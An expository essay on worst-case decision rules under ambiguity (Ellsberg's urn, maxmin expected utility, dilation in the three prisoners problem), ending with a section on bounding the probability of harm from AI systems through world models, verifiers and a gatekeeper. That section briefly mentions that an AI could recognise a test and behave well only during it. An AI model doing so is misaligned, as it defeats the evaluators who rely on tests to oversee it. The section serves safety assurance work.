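In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) quoted Wald's recommendation to use minimax when a distribution over the states of nature "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". They asked what must be true of a person's preferences for them to choose by a worst case.

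### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published the final version in 1989, start from preferences between "acts". An act assigns a lottery to each state. With the urn, the states are the three colours, and the bet on red gives the prize for certain if the ball is red and nothing otherwise. A half-and-half mixture of the bets on black and yellow gives a 50 per cent chance of the prize if the ball is black or yellow. There are six axioms:

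- **Weak order.** The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are consistent: if f is at least as good as g, and g as h, then f is at least as good as h.
- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse. This rules out treating an outcome as infinitely bad.
- **Monotonicity.** An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
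- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two acts in the same proportion with an act that gives the same lottery in every state doesn't change which is preferred.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If someone is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy.** The person prefers some act to some other act.

The new axiom, certainty independence, allows mixing only with acts that pay the same in every state. The traditional version allows mixing with any act, and Ellsberg's common choices violate it. Mixing the bet on red half-and-half with the bet on yellow gives a 50 per cent chance of the prize if red or yellow is drawn. Mixing the bet on black with the bet on yellow in the same way gives a 50 per cent chance if black or yellow is drawn. People who prefer red to black tend to prefer the mixture containing black, because if there are fewer black balls,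 there are more yellow ones. An act that pays the same in every state can't provide this kind of hedge, so the weaker axiom permits the common choices.

Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally ranked bets is never ranked below either one. In the worst case, a bet on black loses with probability 1, and so does a bet on yellow. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them lowers the probability of losing to 2/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls in the urn.

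Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that someone's preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of distributions such that the person ranks each act f by

minimum over P in C of the expected value of u(f) under P.

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The sixth axiom makes C unique. When the only outcomes are winning and losing, maximising this minimum is the same as minimising the worst-case probability of losing.

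The proof assigns a number to each act. Certainty independence makes the number scale with the stakes and rise by a fixed amount when every outcome improves by that amount. Uncertainty aversion means that a mixture scores at least the average of its parts. A function with these properties is the minimum, at each point, of a family of linear functions, just as a dome is the lower edge of the planes that touch it from above. Monotonicity then makes each linear function an expected value under some distribution.

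The theorem justifies the form of the rule but doesn't determine which distributions belong in C. A person with a single distribution satisfies all six axioms, because C may have only one member. Someone who considers only urns with 20 to 40 black balls still makes the common choices, because the worst-case probability of losing is 2/3 for red versus 7/9 for black, and 1/3 for "black or yellow" versus 4/9 for "red or yellow". So an engineer who uses the worst case over every allowed resolution needs a reason beyond the theorem for including them all.

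### A best estimate with a margin for doubt

With the full set of urns, the worst-case rule recommends red over black even if the urn contains a single red ball and 60 that are black or yellow. Red then loses with probability 60/61, and black might lose for certain. Ellsberg expected people to switch to the ambiguous bet well before this point, so his own rule gives some weight to a best estimate:

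ρ × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff).

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. Suppose the best estimate is 30 black balls and ρ is 1/4. The rule then puts the probability of losing at 2/3 for red, 11/12 for black, 1/3 for "black or yellow" and 7/12 for "red or yellow". The common choices follow for any ρ below 1. But if we take away red balls, a person with ρ = 1/4 switches from red to black once fewer than 8 are left.

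Ellsberg's rule also uses a worst case, but over a smaller set of distributions. This set contains each distribution the urn allows, mixed with the best estimate, which has a weight of 1/4. The probability of black then ranges from 1/12 to 7/12 instead of from 0 to 2/3, so the highest probability of losing a bet on black is 11/12, as before.

The Swiss statistician Peter Huber had a similar idea in his work on robust statistics in the 1960s. His contamination model starts with a distribution P₀ that the statistician mostly trusts, and allows a fraction ε of the probability to come from anywhere:

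P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, where Q can be any distribution.

The adversary chooses Q. To make an event A as probable as possible, it puts all of Q on A, so

worst-case P(A) = (1 − ε)P₀(A) + ε.

If the trusted model gives a failure probability of 0.01 and the contamination is 2 per cent, the worst case is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.0298. The best case is 0.0098. (Dempster's construction gives the same figures if we add one random outcome, with probability ε, that is compatible with every state.)

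The worst case cannot fall below ε. If an engineer improved the part until P₀ gave a failure probability of one in a million, the worst case under 2 per cent contamination would still be just over 0.02. For rare failures, ε makes up nearly all of the worst-case probability, and it is usually much harder to measure than the failure rate in the trusted model. To claim a risk of one in a million, an engineer has to show that the model is wrong less than one time in a million.

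### Losses of different sizes

Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath extended the worst case to amounts of money in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They were looking for a way to work out how much capital a bank should hold against a risky position. A measure of risk is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- a position that loses at least as much in every state has at least as high a risk;
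- adding a certain loss of $1 raises the risk by $1;
- doubling a position doubles its risk;
- the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

They proved that, for a finite number of states, every coherent measure is the largest expected loss over some set of distributions. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of failure, so the risk is the worst-case probability of failure.

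A popular measure in banking, the 95 per cent "value at risk", fails the last condition. It is the smallest amount that losses exceed with probability at most 5 per cent. A loan that defaults with probability 0.04 has a value at risk of 0. But if a bank makes two such loans and they default independently, at least one defaults with probability 0.0784, so the value at risk of the pair is above 0.

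As with the sensor, adding the separate risks can overstate the combined risk. Suppose each losing ticket on Ellsberg's urn costs its holder $1. A ticket on black and a ticket on yellow each have a worst-case expected loss of $1, which adds up to $2. But somebody who holds both has an expected loss of about $1.33, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls.

### The case for a single distribution

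Bayesians, who hold that a rational person should act on one probability distribution, argue that the common choices lead to trouble when we put them together. Howard Raiffa made this argument in a comment published alongside Ellsberg's paper. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet counts:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | red | black or yellow |
| Plan B | black | red or yellow |

Someone with the common preferences prefers plan A's bet whichever way the coin lands. But both plans win with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the colour of the ball, so the chance of winning gives no reason to prefer either plan.

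The same thing happens without a coin. A person who holds both the bet on red and the bet on "black or yellow" is certain to win exactly one of them, and so is a person who holds the bets on black and on "red or yellow". Someone who pays a dollar to exchange black for red, and another dollar to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", has spent two dollars to swap one guaranteed $100 for another.

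A defender of the worst case can answer that the rule should apply to the whole plan. The worst-case probability of losing is 1/2 for both plans, so the person is indifferent between them and has no reason to pay. In his later doctoral thesis, Ellsberg replied that the coin either changes the problem, making the example irrelevant, or doesn't make the Bayesian preference compelling. I think the defender's answer works, but it makes the rule harder to apply. An engineer can't safely choose each component by its own worst case, because the resolution that is worst for one component may be harmless to another. She has to work out the whole machine's worst case for each combination of components.

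A different complaint is that the rule ignores how plausible each resolution is. Suppose we draw balls from the urn, putting each one back, and get 50 black and 50 yellow. An urn with only one black ball would produce this sample with probability far below one in 10⁵⁰. But the sample doesn't make that urn impossible, so the worst-case probability of losing a bet on black is still 89/90.

Defenders usually accept this and drop the implausible urns. Ellsberg uses only the distributions that still seem "reasonable", and his ρ rises as evidence comes in. But somebody has to decide which distributions are reasonable, and the worst case is often right at the boundary of that set. A Bayesian can fairly ask why an urn just inside the boundary should determine the choice while one just outside it is ignored.

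The machine with the switch shows how ignoring plausibility can lead to a poor choice. Its part fails with probability 0.1 if the switch is up and 0.3 if it is down. Suppose the engineer could buy a different part that fails with probability 0.29 in either position. An engineer following the worst-case rule would buy it, because 0.29 is less than 0.3. But the new part nearly triples the failure rate if the switch is up and barely lowers it if the switch is down. Buying it lowers the average risk only if the switch is down more than 95 per cent of the time.

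The rule also tends to protect existing practice. Someone following it would choose a familiar part with a known failure probability of 0.1 over a new one whose probability is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.12, even if the best estimate for the new part is 0.05. Unless someone installs the new part, there will be no records to narrow that range. Ellsberg noticed this bias, and thought some people would see it as a reason to adopt the rule and others as a reason to reject it.

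He also imagined a Bayesian objecting that the rule counts the bad possibilities twice, since a best estimate already gives them their proper weight. His cautious chooser replies that the estimate is based on very little information. The chooser would rely on it to bet pennies, but when the stakes are high he prefers actions whose expected results don't depend much on which distribution is right, even though he doesn't expect the worst.

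This reply is more convincing for some decisions than for others. If the engineer has promised a customer that the failure probability will not exceed 0.295, only the 0.29 part meets that limit. If a saboteur sets the switch after seeing which part she bought, it will be down whenever that hurts her, so 0.3 is the right figure for the original part. But if she is buying one part for her own use and a careful technician controls the switch, I don't see a good reason to accept a failure probability of 0.29.

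### Raiffa's hedge

Raiffa also argued that people can remove the ambiguity themselves. If a bet on yellow is on offer as well, toss a fair coin, bet on black if it lands heads and bet on yellow if it lands tails. With b black balls, the probability of losing is

½(1 − b/90) + ½(1 − (60 − b)/90) = 2/3.

This probability is the same as for red and doesn't depend on b. If we remove one red ball, the coin is better than red in every possible urn, because its probability of losing is 59/89 and red's is 60/89.

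The hedge requires a bet on yellow, but Ellsberg's first choice offers only red and black. Tossing a coin to choose between those two gives a worst-case probability of losing of 5/6, which is higher than for a bet on red. Ellsberg noted that people who could choose their colour freely might toss a coin, and that this might change their answers.

The hedge also requires that whoever fills the urn not know the result of the coin toss, either because the urn is filled first or because the result is hidden. An adversary who sees heads can leave out the black balls, and one who sees tails can leave out the yellow ones, so the probability of losing is 1. What Rabin's scheduler could do also depended on this order of choice and chance.

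Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested the hedge with two urns. One held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow. Some groups had a fourth option, in which a third party tossed a fair coin after the draw and the experimenter placed the subject's bet on green or yellow according to the result. This option wins with probability 0.5, and white with probability 0.49.

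Some subjects also watched short videos. One explained that the coin wins half the time if the ball is green and half the time if it is yellow. Another explained that once the coin has landed, nobody knows the chance of winning. Both are true. The table shows what subjects chose, in groups of 44 to 60 people:

| Videos | White, no coin option | White, coin option | Coin, coin option |
|---|---|---|---|
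| none | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| only the one about the ball | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The videos contained no new information about the payoffs, so Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many subjects hadn't fully understood the problem. After both videos, far fewer people chose white when the coin was available than when it wasn't. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the team chose to test for it only after seeing the data. The rise from 45 to 58 per cent without the coin option could easily be due to chance.

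Neither the Bayesian argument nor the worst-case rule fits all the choices. The 58 per cent who chose white without the coin option had seen the Bayesian argument and weren't persuaded. But the 23 per cent who chose white with the coin on offer also broke the worst-case rule, because the coin would have given them a better chance whatever was in the urn. The coin's advantage was only one percentage point, so some of them may not have cared.

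The hedge's main weakness in practice, which the second video points out, is that people will want to abandon the coin's result. Suppose somebody bets on Ellsberg's original urn and the coin toss selects black. The bet on black has a worst-case probability of losing of 1, so red now looks better by the same rule, and the person will want to switch or toss again. Preferences that change after evidence arrives are a general problem for worst-case rules, as the three prisoners problem shows. An experimenter who places the bet on the person's behalf removes the temptation.

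Kuzmics and colleagues also cite a stronger conclusion, which Kuzmics drew in 2017 from a theorem of Wald's. If people can randomise and keep to the result, whatever they choose out of ambiguity aversion in any single decision problem is also a best choice under some ordinary distribution. A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that this distribution may change from problem to problem. Buying the 0.29 part makes sense to a Bayesian who thinks the switch is down at least 95 per cent of the time. If the original part had failed more often with the switch up, the rule's choice would have made sense only to a Bayesian who thinks the switch is up at least that often.

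*Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) studies an employer who leaves a worker unsure how their pay will be calculated. The employer can profit from the worker's aversion to ambiguity if the worker must choose a single action, but not if the worker can hedge by randomising. The paper adds that theorists still disagree about whether tossing a coin in one's head removes uncertainty.

### Regret and Hurwicz's compromise

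Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, is another rule that doesn't need a distribution. A bet's regret in a given urn is its probability of losing minus the lowest probability of losing among the bets available in that urn. The rule picks the bet whose largest regret is smallest.

In Ellsberg's first choice, betting on red has its largest regret, 1/3, when all 60 balls are black, because red then loses with probability 2/3 and black with probability 1/3. Betting on black has its largest regret, also 1/3, when there are no black balls. The rule is therefore indifferent, and the same calculation gives a tie in the second choice. If we take away one red ball, the rule recommends black, but many of Ellsberg's subjects stayed with the known bet.

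Minimizing the largest regret works much better in the example of the two parts. The original part's largest regret is 0.01, when the switch is down, and the 0.29 part's is 0.19, when the switch is up. The rule therefore selects the original part.

The weakness of minimax regret is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Adding a bet on yellow to Ellsberg's first choice leaves red's largest regret at 1/3 but raises black's to 2/3, because yellow would win with probability 2/3 if the urn held no black balls. Red becomes strictly better than black, although the chances of winning either bet are unchanged. Sinn (1980) found this dependence on the other options unconvincing.

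Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With weight w on the worst case, the figures for the probability of losing are:

- red: 2/3;
- black: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1/3 = 1/3 + 2w/3;
- black or yellow: 1/3;
- red or yellow: w × 2/3 + (1 − w) × 0 = 2w/3.

If w is above 1/2, the rule gives the common choices. If w is below 1/2, it gives the choices of Ellsberg's smaller group. At exactly 1/2 both choices are ties. The next table compares the rules, using a weight of 0.75 for Hurwicz:

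| Rule | Red or black? | Black-or-yellow or red-or-yellow? | Original part or 0.29 part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst case | red | black or yellow | 0.29 part |
| average, equal weights | tie | tie | original |
| minimax regret | tie | tie | original |
| Hurwicz, w = 0.75 | red | black or yellow | original |

Hurwicz's rule matches the common choices and also avoids the 0.29 part, but the problem provides no basis for setting w at 0.75, and at 0.96 the rule would recommend that part. On Ellsberg's urn, a weight of 0.75 gives the same figures as Ellsberg's rule with ρ = 1/2, because his best estimate of 30 black balls lies halfway between the extremes. The two rules give different figures once a sample suggests that most of the 60 balls are black, because Ellsberg's estimate changes with the sample. Hurwicz's figures change only when the evidence rules out an urn at one of the extremes.

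## Three prisoners: how the worst case changes when evidence arrives

Ellsberg's subjects learned nothing more about the urn before they bet, but an engineer usually learns something before she acts, from a sensor reading or a fault report. She then conditions on it, meaning that she revises her probabilities. With a single distribution, the new probability of an event is the probability that the event and the observation both occur, divided by the probability of the observation. When some variables have no distribution, there are several ways to condition, and they can contradict each other. The standard example is a puzzle about three prisoners. Halpern notes that Martin Gardner and Frederick Mosteller both discussed it in the 1960s.

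### The warden's answer

Prisoners A, B and C are awaiting execution. A fair lottery has picked one of them for a pardon, but the result is secret. A asks the warden to name one of the other two who will die. At least one of B and C must die, so A argues that the answer can't reveal anything about his own chances. The warden, who knows the result and never lies, says "B".

If C has the pardon, the warden has to say "B", and if B has it, he has to say "C". If A has it, he can say either, and nobody knows how he picks. That choice is the unresolved variable. Write q for the probability that he says "B" when A has the pardon. He can then say "B" in two ways:

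- A has the pardon and the warden picks "B", with probability q/3;
- C has the pardon, with probability 1/3.

A's chance of a pardon after hearing "B" is therefore

(q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q),

which rises from 0 to 1/2 as q goes from 0 to 1. After "C" we replace q with 1 − q and get (1 − q)/(2 − q), which has the same range. A's risk, the probability that he dies, is 1 minus these figures:

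| q | Probability of "B" | Risk after "B" | Probability of "C" | Risk after "C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 5/12 | 4/5 | 7/12 | 4/7 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 7/12 | 4/7 | 5/12 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

Before the warden speaks, A's risk is exactly 2/3 for every q. After he says "B", it can be anything from 1/2 to 1, depending on q, so the worst case rises to 1. It would also have risen to 1 if he had said "C".

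No single warden can make both answers raise the risk above 2/3, because in each row of the table the two risks, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, average 2/3. The worst case after "B" comes from a warden who avoids saying "B" whenever he can, and the worst case after "C" comes from one who says "B" whenever he can. Saias found the same thing in Rabin's lottery.

### Dilation

Statisticians call this effect dilation. An observation dilates an event if every possible result widens the range between the event's best-case and worst-case probabilities. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) credit I. J. Good with revealing the effect in 1974, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) with studying it in depth.

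Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed that dilation requires at least one distribution in the set under which the event and the observation are independent. For A, this is the distribution with q = 1/2, which leaves his risk at 2/3 after either answer. Such a distribution must exist here because the answer "B" raises A's risk for some values of q and lowers it for others, and his risk after that answer varies continuously with q, so some value in between leaves it unchanged.

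In Peter Walley's example of dilation, which Grünwald and Halpern retell in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss is fair on its own, but the second may depend on the first in any way. Before we see the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. After we see it, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because the two tosses might always match or always differ.

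Missing data can have the same effect. Gong and Meng invent a poll that asks people whether they will vote for Clinton or Trump and which party they identify with. 40 per cent of people answer both questions, 20 per cent give only their vote, 20 per cent give only their party and 20 per cent answer neither. Clinton's share could then be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Among Republicans it could be from 17 to 83 per cent, and the range among Democrats is the same because the made-up answers are symmetrical.

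### Keeping every compatible outcome

Benveniste and Raclet condition differently. Their mixed systems keep every random outcome that is compatible with the observation and rescale the probabilities. They don't discuss the prisoners, but their rule applies here, with the winner of the lottery as the random outcome. Hearing "B" rules out B as the winner and leaves A and C, whose probabilities rise from 1/3 to 1/2 each. A's risk is now exactly 1/2, so the worst case has fallen from 2/3. The same reasoning gives 1/2 after "C".

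This is Dempster's rule of conditioning. For an event E and an observation O, it gives

worst-case P(E given O) = (supremum over r of P_r(E and O)) / (supremum over r of P_r(O)).

Conditioning every distribution separately, which statisticians call the generalized Bayes rule, gives instead

worst-case P(E given O) = supremum over r of (P_r(E and O) / P_r(O)).

In Dempster's formula, the numerator and denominator can come from different resolutions. For A's death and the answer "B", the numerator is 1/3 for every q, and the denominator is largest, at 2/3, when q = 1. The rule therefore amounts to assuming that the warden says "B" whenever he can. After "C", it amounts to assuming q = 0. In *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, Fagin and Halpern describe the kind of process that would justify the rule, one that produces the observed event whenever possible. A real warden might favor one name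 this way, but he can't favor both. *Updating Probabilities* similarly concludes that no policy of the warden's makes it correct, after both answers, to cross out the named prisoner and treat the other two as still equally likely.

Benveniste and Raclet define risk as a pessimistic evaluation, but for A the figure of 1/2 is the best case. For C it is the worst case, because C's risk after "B" is q/(1 + q), which is at most 1/2. Dempster's rule uses the resolution that makes the observation most probable, which may help or hurt the person asking. Its figure is either equal to the true worst case or too low, because it divides by the highest probability the observation can have.

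The probability that the mixed system gives after evidence arrives can be far too low. The sensor with no backup has failed by the end of an hour with probability 0.0036. Suppose that a healthy sensor may send a message saying that it works, that a failed one can't, and that nobody knows how often healthy sensors send it. If no message arrives, the mixed system leaves the probability of failure at 0.0036, because either a healthy or a failed sensor could be silent. But if healthy sensors always send the message, a silent sensor must have failed, so the worst-case probability of failure is 1.

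The two formulas agree whenever the unresolved choices can't change the probability of the observation, because the denominator is then the same for every resolution. An engineer can check whether this condition holds before trusting a conditional risk from a mixed system.

Gong and Meng take the puzzle in this form from Persi Diaconis's 1978 review of Shafer's book on belief functions and from a 1983 report by Diaconis and Zabell, *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule*. In the review, Diaconis discussed the paradoxical result of Dempster's rule and suggested the range from 0 to 1/2 for A's chance of a pardon. He also asked about the geometric rule, which divides the lowest probability of "E and O" by the lowest probability of O to get a best case. It makes A certain to die:

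| Way of conditioning | Risk after "B" | Risk after "C" | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| every distribution separately | 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 | any |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 after "B", 0 after "C" |
| geometric rule | 1 | 1 | 0 after "B", 1 after "C" |
| warden tosses a fair coin | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Gong and Meng also describe a case where Dempster's rule gives a sensible answer. A boxer is about to fight a wrestler, nobody knows their chances, and somebody tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule gives the boxer a probability of 1/2. That is right if the witness means that the coin decided the fight. If he saw two results that happened to agree, conditioning every distribution makes more sense, and the boxer's chance could still be anything from 0 to 1. Shafer argued in 1985 that conditioning needs a "protocol",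 a statement of what somebody could have learned as well as what they did learn.

### Insurance at 0.8

Suppose that A's death would cost his family 1 unit of money, and an insurer offers full cover for 0.8. The family follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which is to minimise worst-case expected loss. Before the warden speaks, going without cover has an expected cost of exactly 2/3, so the family declines. Whichever answer the warden gives, going without cover then has a worst-case expected cost of 1, so the family buys.

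The family therefore pays 0.8 whatever the warden says. Buying at the start would have had the same result, but the family rejected that as worse than never buying. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. It can't happen to someone with a single distribution, because their two risks average 2/3 and so can't both be above 0.8.

A family that foresees this would pay up to 0.13, the difference between 0.8 and 2/3, to stop the warden from speaking. By contrast, free information never worsens the expected result for someone with a single distribution. Grünwald and Halpern (2004) report in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that Seidenfeld regarded this willingness to pay for ignorance as evidence against making minimax decisions after the observation.

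Dempster's rule avoids the problem at a price of 0.8 but not at 0.6. The family buys cover at 0.6 beforehand, because 0.6 is less than 2/3. After either answer it values the cover at 0.5, so it will sell it back for 0.55. It then loses 0.05 whichever answer it hears, which Gong and Meng call a sure loss. Conditioning every distribution separately can't lead to a sure loss of this kind, but it is the most prone to dilation of the three rules they compare.

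### Fixing the policy first

The family could choose a complete plan before the warden speaks and then stick to it. There are four plans that don't involve tossing a coin:

| Plan | Expected cost if q = 0 | If q = 1/2 | If q = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never buy | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| always buy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| buy only after "B" | 0.6 | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
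| buy only after "C" | 0.867 | 0.733 | 0.6 | 0.867 |

"Never buy" is best, and mixing the plans at random can't improve on it. With q = 1/2, any chance of buying raises the expected cost above 2/3.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict between the plan and the later decision as a difference between two games. If the adversary chooses a distribution before the observation, the best response is the best complete plan. If it chooses after the observation, the best response is to condition every distribution and then minimise the worst case. A warden's habits exist before he answers, so the family is playing the first game, in which the adversary chooses before the observation.

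The insurer may be in a different position if it sells cover after the warden has spoken, to customers who know his habits. Suppose it charges 0.8. If q = 0, they will buy only after he says "B", when A is certain to die, and the insurer will lose 0.2 on every sale. The only price that protects it against every warden is 1, the worst-case probability that A dies, given the warden's answer.

Sticking to the plan requires discipline, because after "B" the family has to decline cover at 0.8 even though it can't rule out that A is certain to die. An engineer would also have to work out in advance how to respond to every possible observation, and ten yes-or-no readings have 1,024 possible results.

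### Ignoring the answer

"Never buy" is also what the family would do if it ignored the warden. In their 2004 paper, Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring an observation is the minimax choice if we know the distribution of the quantity we care about, we know nothing about how the observation relates to it, and our loss depends only on that quantity and our action. Their example is a doctor who learns a patient's address before deciding whether the patient has flu or tuberculosis. Tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but the doctor doesn't know which ones.

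Suppose the probability of tuberculosis is 1/3 and a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1. A doctor who ignores the address always diagnoses flu and has an expected loss of 1/3. A doctor who conditions on the address knows only that the probability of tuberculosis is between 0 and 1. To minimise her worst-case expected loss, she has to choose between the diagnoses by tossing a fair coin, and her expected loss is 1/2.

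Ignoring the address works because its expected loss is the same for every relationship between address and disease. One possibility is that they are independent, and then using the address can't help. So no other policy has a lower worst case.

The family knows more than the doctor, because a warden who says "B" has ruled out a pardon for B. But the argument still applies to any loss that depends only on whether A dies, since A's fate and the warden's answer are independent when q = 1/2.

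Ignoring the warden's answer is not the best policy for every loss. Gong and Meng let A swap identities with C after hearing "B", which turns the puzzle into the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant may switch doors after the host opens a losing one. If q is the probability that the warden says "B" when A is to be pardoned, C's chance of a pardon is now 1/(1 + q). This is at least 1/2, and A's chance is at most 1/2, so A should swap whatever q is. Averaged over both possible answers, swapping with the prisoner the warden didn't name gives A a 2/3 chance of a pardon. Always swapping with C, whatever the warden says, gives only 1/3.

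If the family ignores the answer, it also can't use partial knowledge about the warden. For example, if former prisoners report that he picks "B" at most one time in ten when he has a choice, buying cover only after "B" keeps the family's expected cost to at most 0.627, compared with 0.667 if it never buys.

Learning from a few past cases can still do worse than ignoring the observation. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's calculations, a statistician starts with a uniform distribution over the possible relationships between the observation and the answer, and sees four past cases. One kind of wrong prediction carries 1.4 times the loss of the other. If the observation is irrelevant, the statistician's expected loss is about 14 per cent higher than that of someone who ignores it. But if the observation determines the answer, the statistician predicts correctly, while someone who ignores it is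 wrong half the time.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003) require a person's set of distributions to be rectangular. In a rectangular set, combining any allowed distribution for the observation with any allowed conditional distribution after each possible result gives a distribution that is also in the set. Grünwald and Halpern show that if the set is rectangular and every observation is possible, conditioning every distribution and then minimising the worst case gives the same decisions as the best complete plan, whatever the losses. The condition resembles the rectangularity condition in robust Markov decision processes.

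The prisoners' set isn't rectangular, because one number, q, fixes both the risk after "B" and the risk after "C". We could make it rectangular by adding every missing combination of the two risks, including a risk of 1 after both answers. A's worst-case risk would then be 1 before the warden speaks, so the family would buy cover at 0.8 both before and after, which is consistent. But the enlarged set contains distributions under which A was certain to die from the start, so it no longer fixes A's initial risk, the one probability the family knew exactly because everybody knows that the lottery was fair.

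We could remove distributions instead. Any subset of the original family with two different values of q is missing some combinations, so only subsets with a single q are rectangular. We would therefore have to assume a particular warden, and then we would no longer need a worst case.

### Accepting the wider range

Some statisticians don't think this result needs fixing. Before the warden spoke, his habits made no difference to A's risk, because their effects on the two answers cancelled out. Now that he has said "B", his habits do matter, and A doesn't know them, so these statisticians consider a range from 1/2 to 1 correct. Gong and Meng say that this is the most widely accepted solution to the puzzle. Wheeler, in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, a comment on their paper, points out that Walley's theory of lower previsions, which starts from acceptable betting prices, avoids all the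 anomalies they discuss except dilation.

Gong and Meng think how serious dilation is depends on what the range is for. If the range estimates some true probability, an observation that is sure to widen it defeats the purpose of observing. If it gives the prices at which someone would bet, a wider range only means they turn down more bets. This defence doesn't help the family, which can't abstain because it must either hold the insurance or go without.

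Accepting dilation also means accepting that some ranges never narrow. Suppose the machine's switch stays in one position for ten days and the part, which we replace daily, fails every day. The part fails three times as often with the switch down, so this is strong evidence for "down". But as with the sample from Ellsberg's urn, the evidence leaves even very implausible distributions in the set, so the probability of "up" can still be anything from 0 to 1. Gong and Meng prove this for any event that starts with the full range, provided the observation has a positive probability under every distribution. Under Dempster's rule, however, the ten failures reduce the probability of "up" to at most (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049.

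In *Comment*, another response to the paper, Augustin and Schollmeyer describe all three rules as ranges over different sets of conditional probabilities, which suggests compromises between them. For example, A could keep only the wardens who are at least 80 per cent as likely to give the answer he heard as the warden most likely to give it. After "B" that leaves q between 0.6 and 1 and a worst-case risk of 0.625. By symmetry, the worst case after "C" is the same, so A's worst-case risk again falls below 2/3 whatever he hears, and somebody can still take money from him with certainty. Lowering the threshold to 75 per cent includes the warden who tosses a fair coin, which brings the worst case back to 2/3 and removes the sure loss.

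## Bounding the probability of harm from an AI system

An AI system that helps run a power grid, or fetches things for somebody at home, has many unresolved variables, such as what its users will ask for and how people nearby will move. Some researchers want developers to show that the probability of harm stays below a cap however these variables turn out, which means bounding the worst-case probability. This is harder than in the prisoners puzzle, where everybody knew that the lottery was fair and only the warden's habit was unknown, because people first have to build a model of the AI system and its surroundings. Any bound then depends on which possibilities they include in the model.

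### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example by requiring that the probability of injuring someone within a year be at most one in a million. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

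The world model can contain both random and unresolved variables. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest instead listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may involve chance. The verifier then has to check the specification for every behaviour in the set.

David Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, made this approach the basis of a research programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Another reason to leave variables without a distribution, he says, is that some spaces of possibilities have no natural way of measuring their parts, so "all equally likely" has no definite meaning there.

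His plan centres on a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI system act only within verified limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and would search for proofs that the system stays within its limits. People would audit the world model, and a small program would check each proof. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof, because a wrong proof would fail the check.

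### What a test measures

Developers usually assess an AI model by giving it a fixed set of questions and counting the unsafe answers, which gives an average over the questions they chose. Suppose a model always gives a dangerous answer to one particular question in 10,000 and answers the rest safely. A test of 1,000 questions drawn at random will miss the problem with probability 0.90. The average risk of 0.0001 applies to users who pick their questions at random. A user who wants the dangerous answer will look for the question that produces it, so the worst-case probability for that user is 1.

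Developers also hire skilled people to look for such questions, but these people can't try everything. Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls current tests spot checks and adds that an AI system could recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple would prefer a bound that holds for every plausible starting condition, even when there are infinitely many.

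Testing can support a numerical claim if conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. This evidence is fairly weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still pass with probability 0.37. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. A worst-case bound would still hold then, provided the model's set of driver behaviours included the more aggressive driving.

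### Search and certificate

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no numerical guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. ARIA's plans for machine learning drew on four of the levels:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| V6 | probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| V7 | the same eventual coverage, with a search that uses the system's internal states and can start where trouble seems likeliest |
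| V8 | as V7, plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| V9 | a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is 0 |

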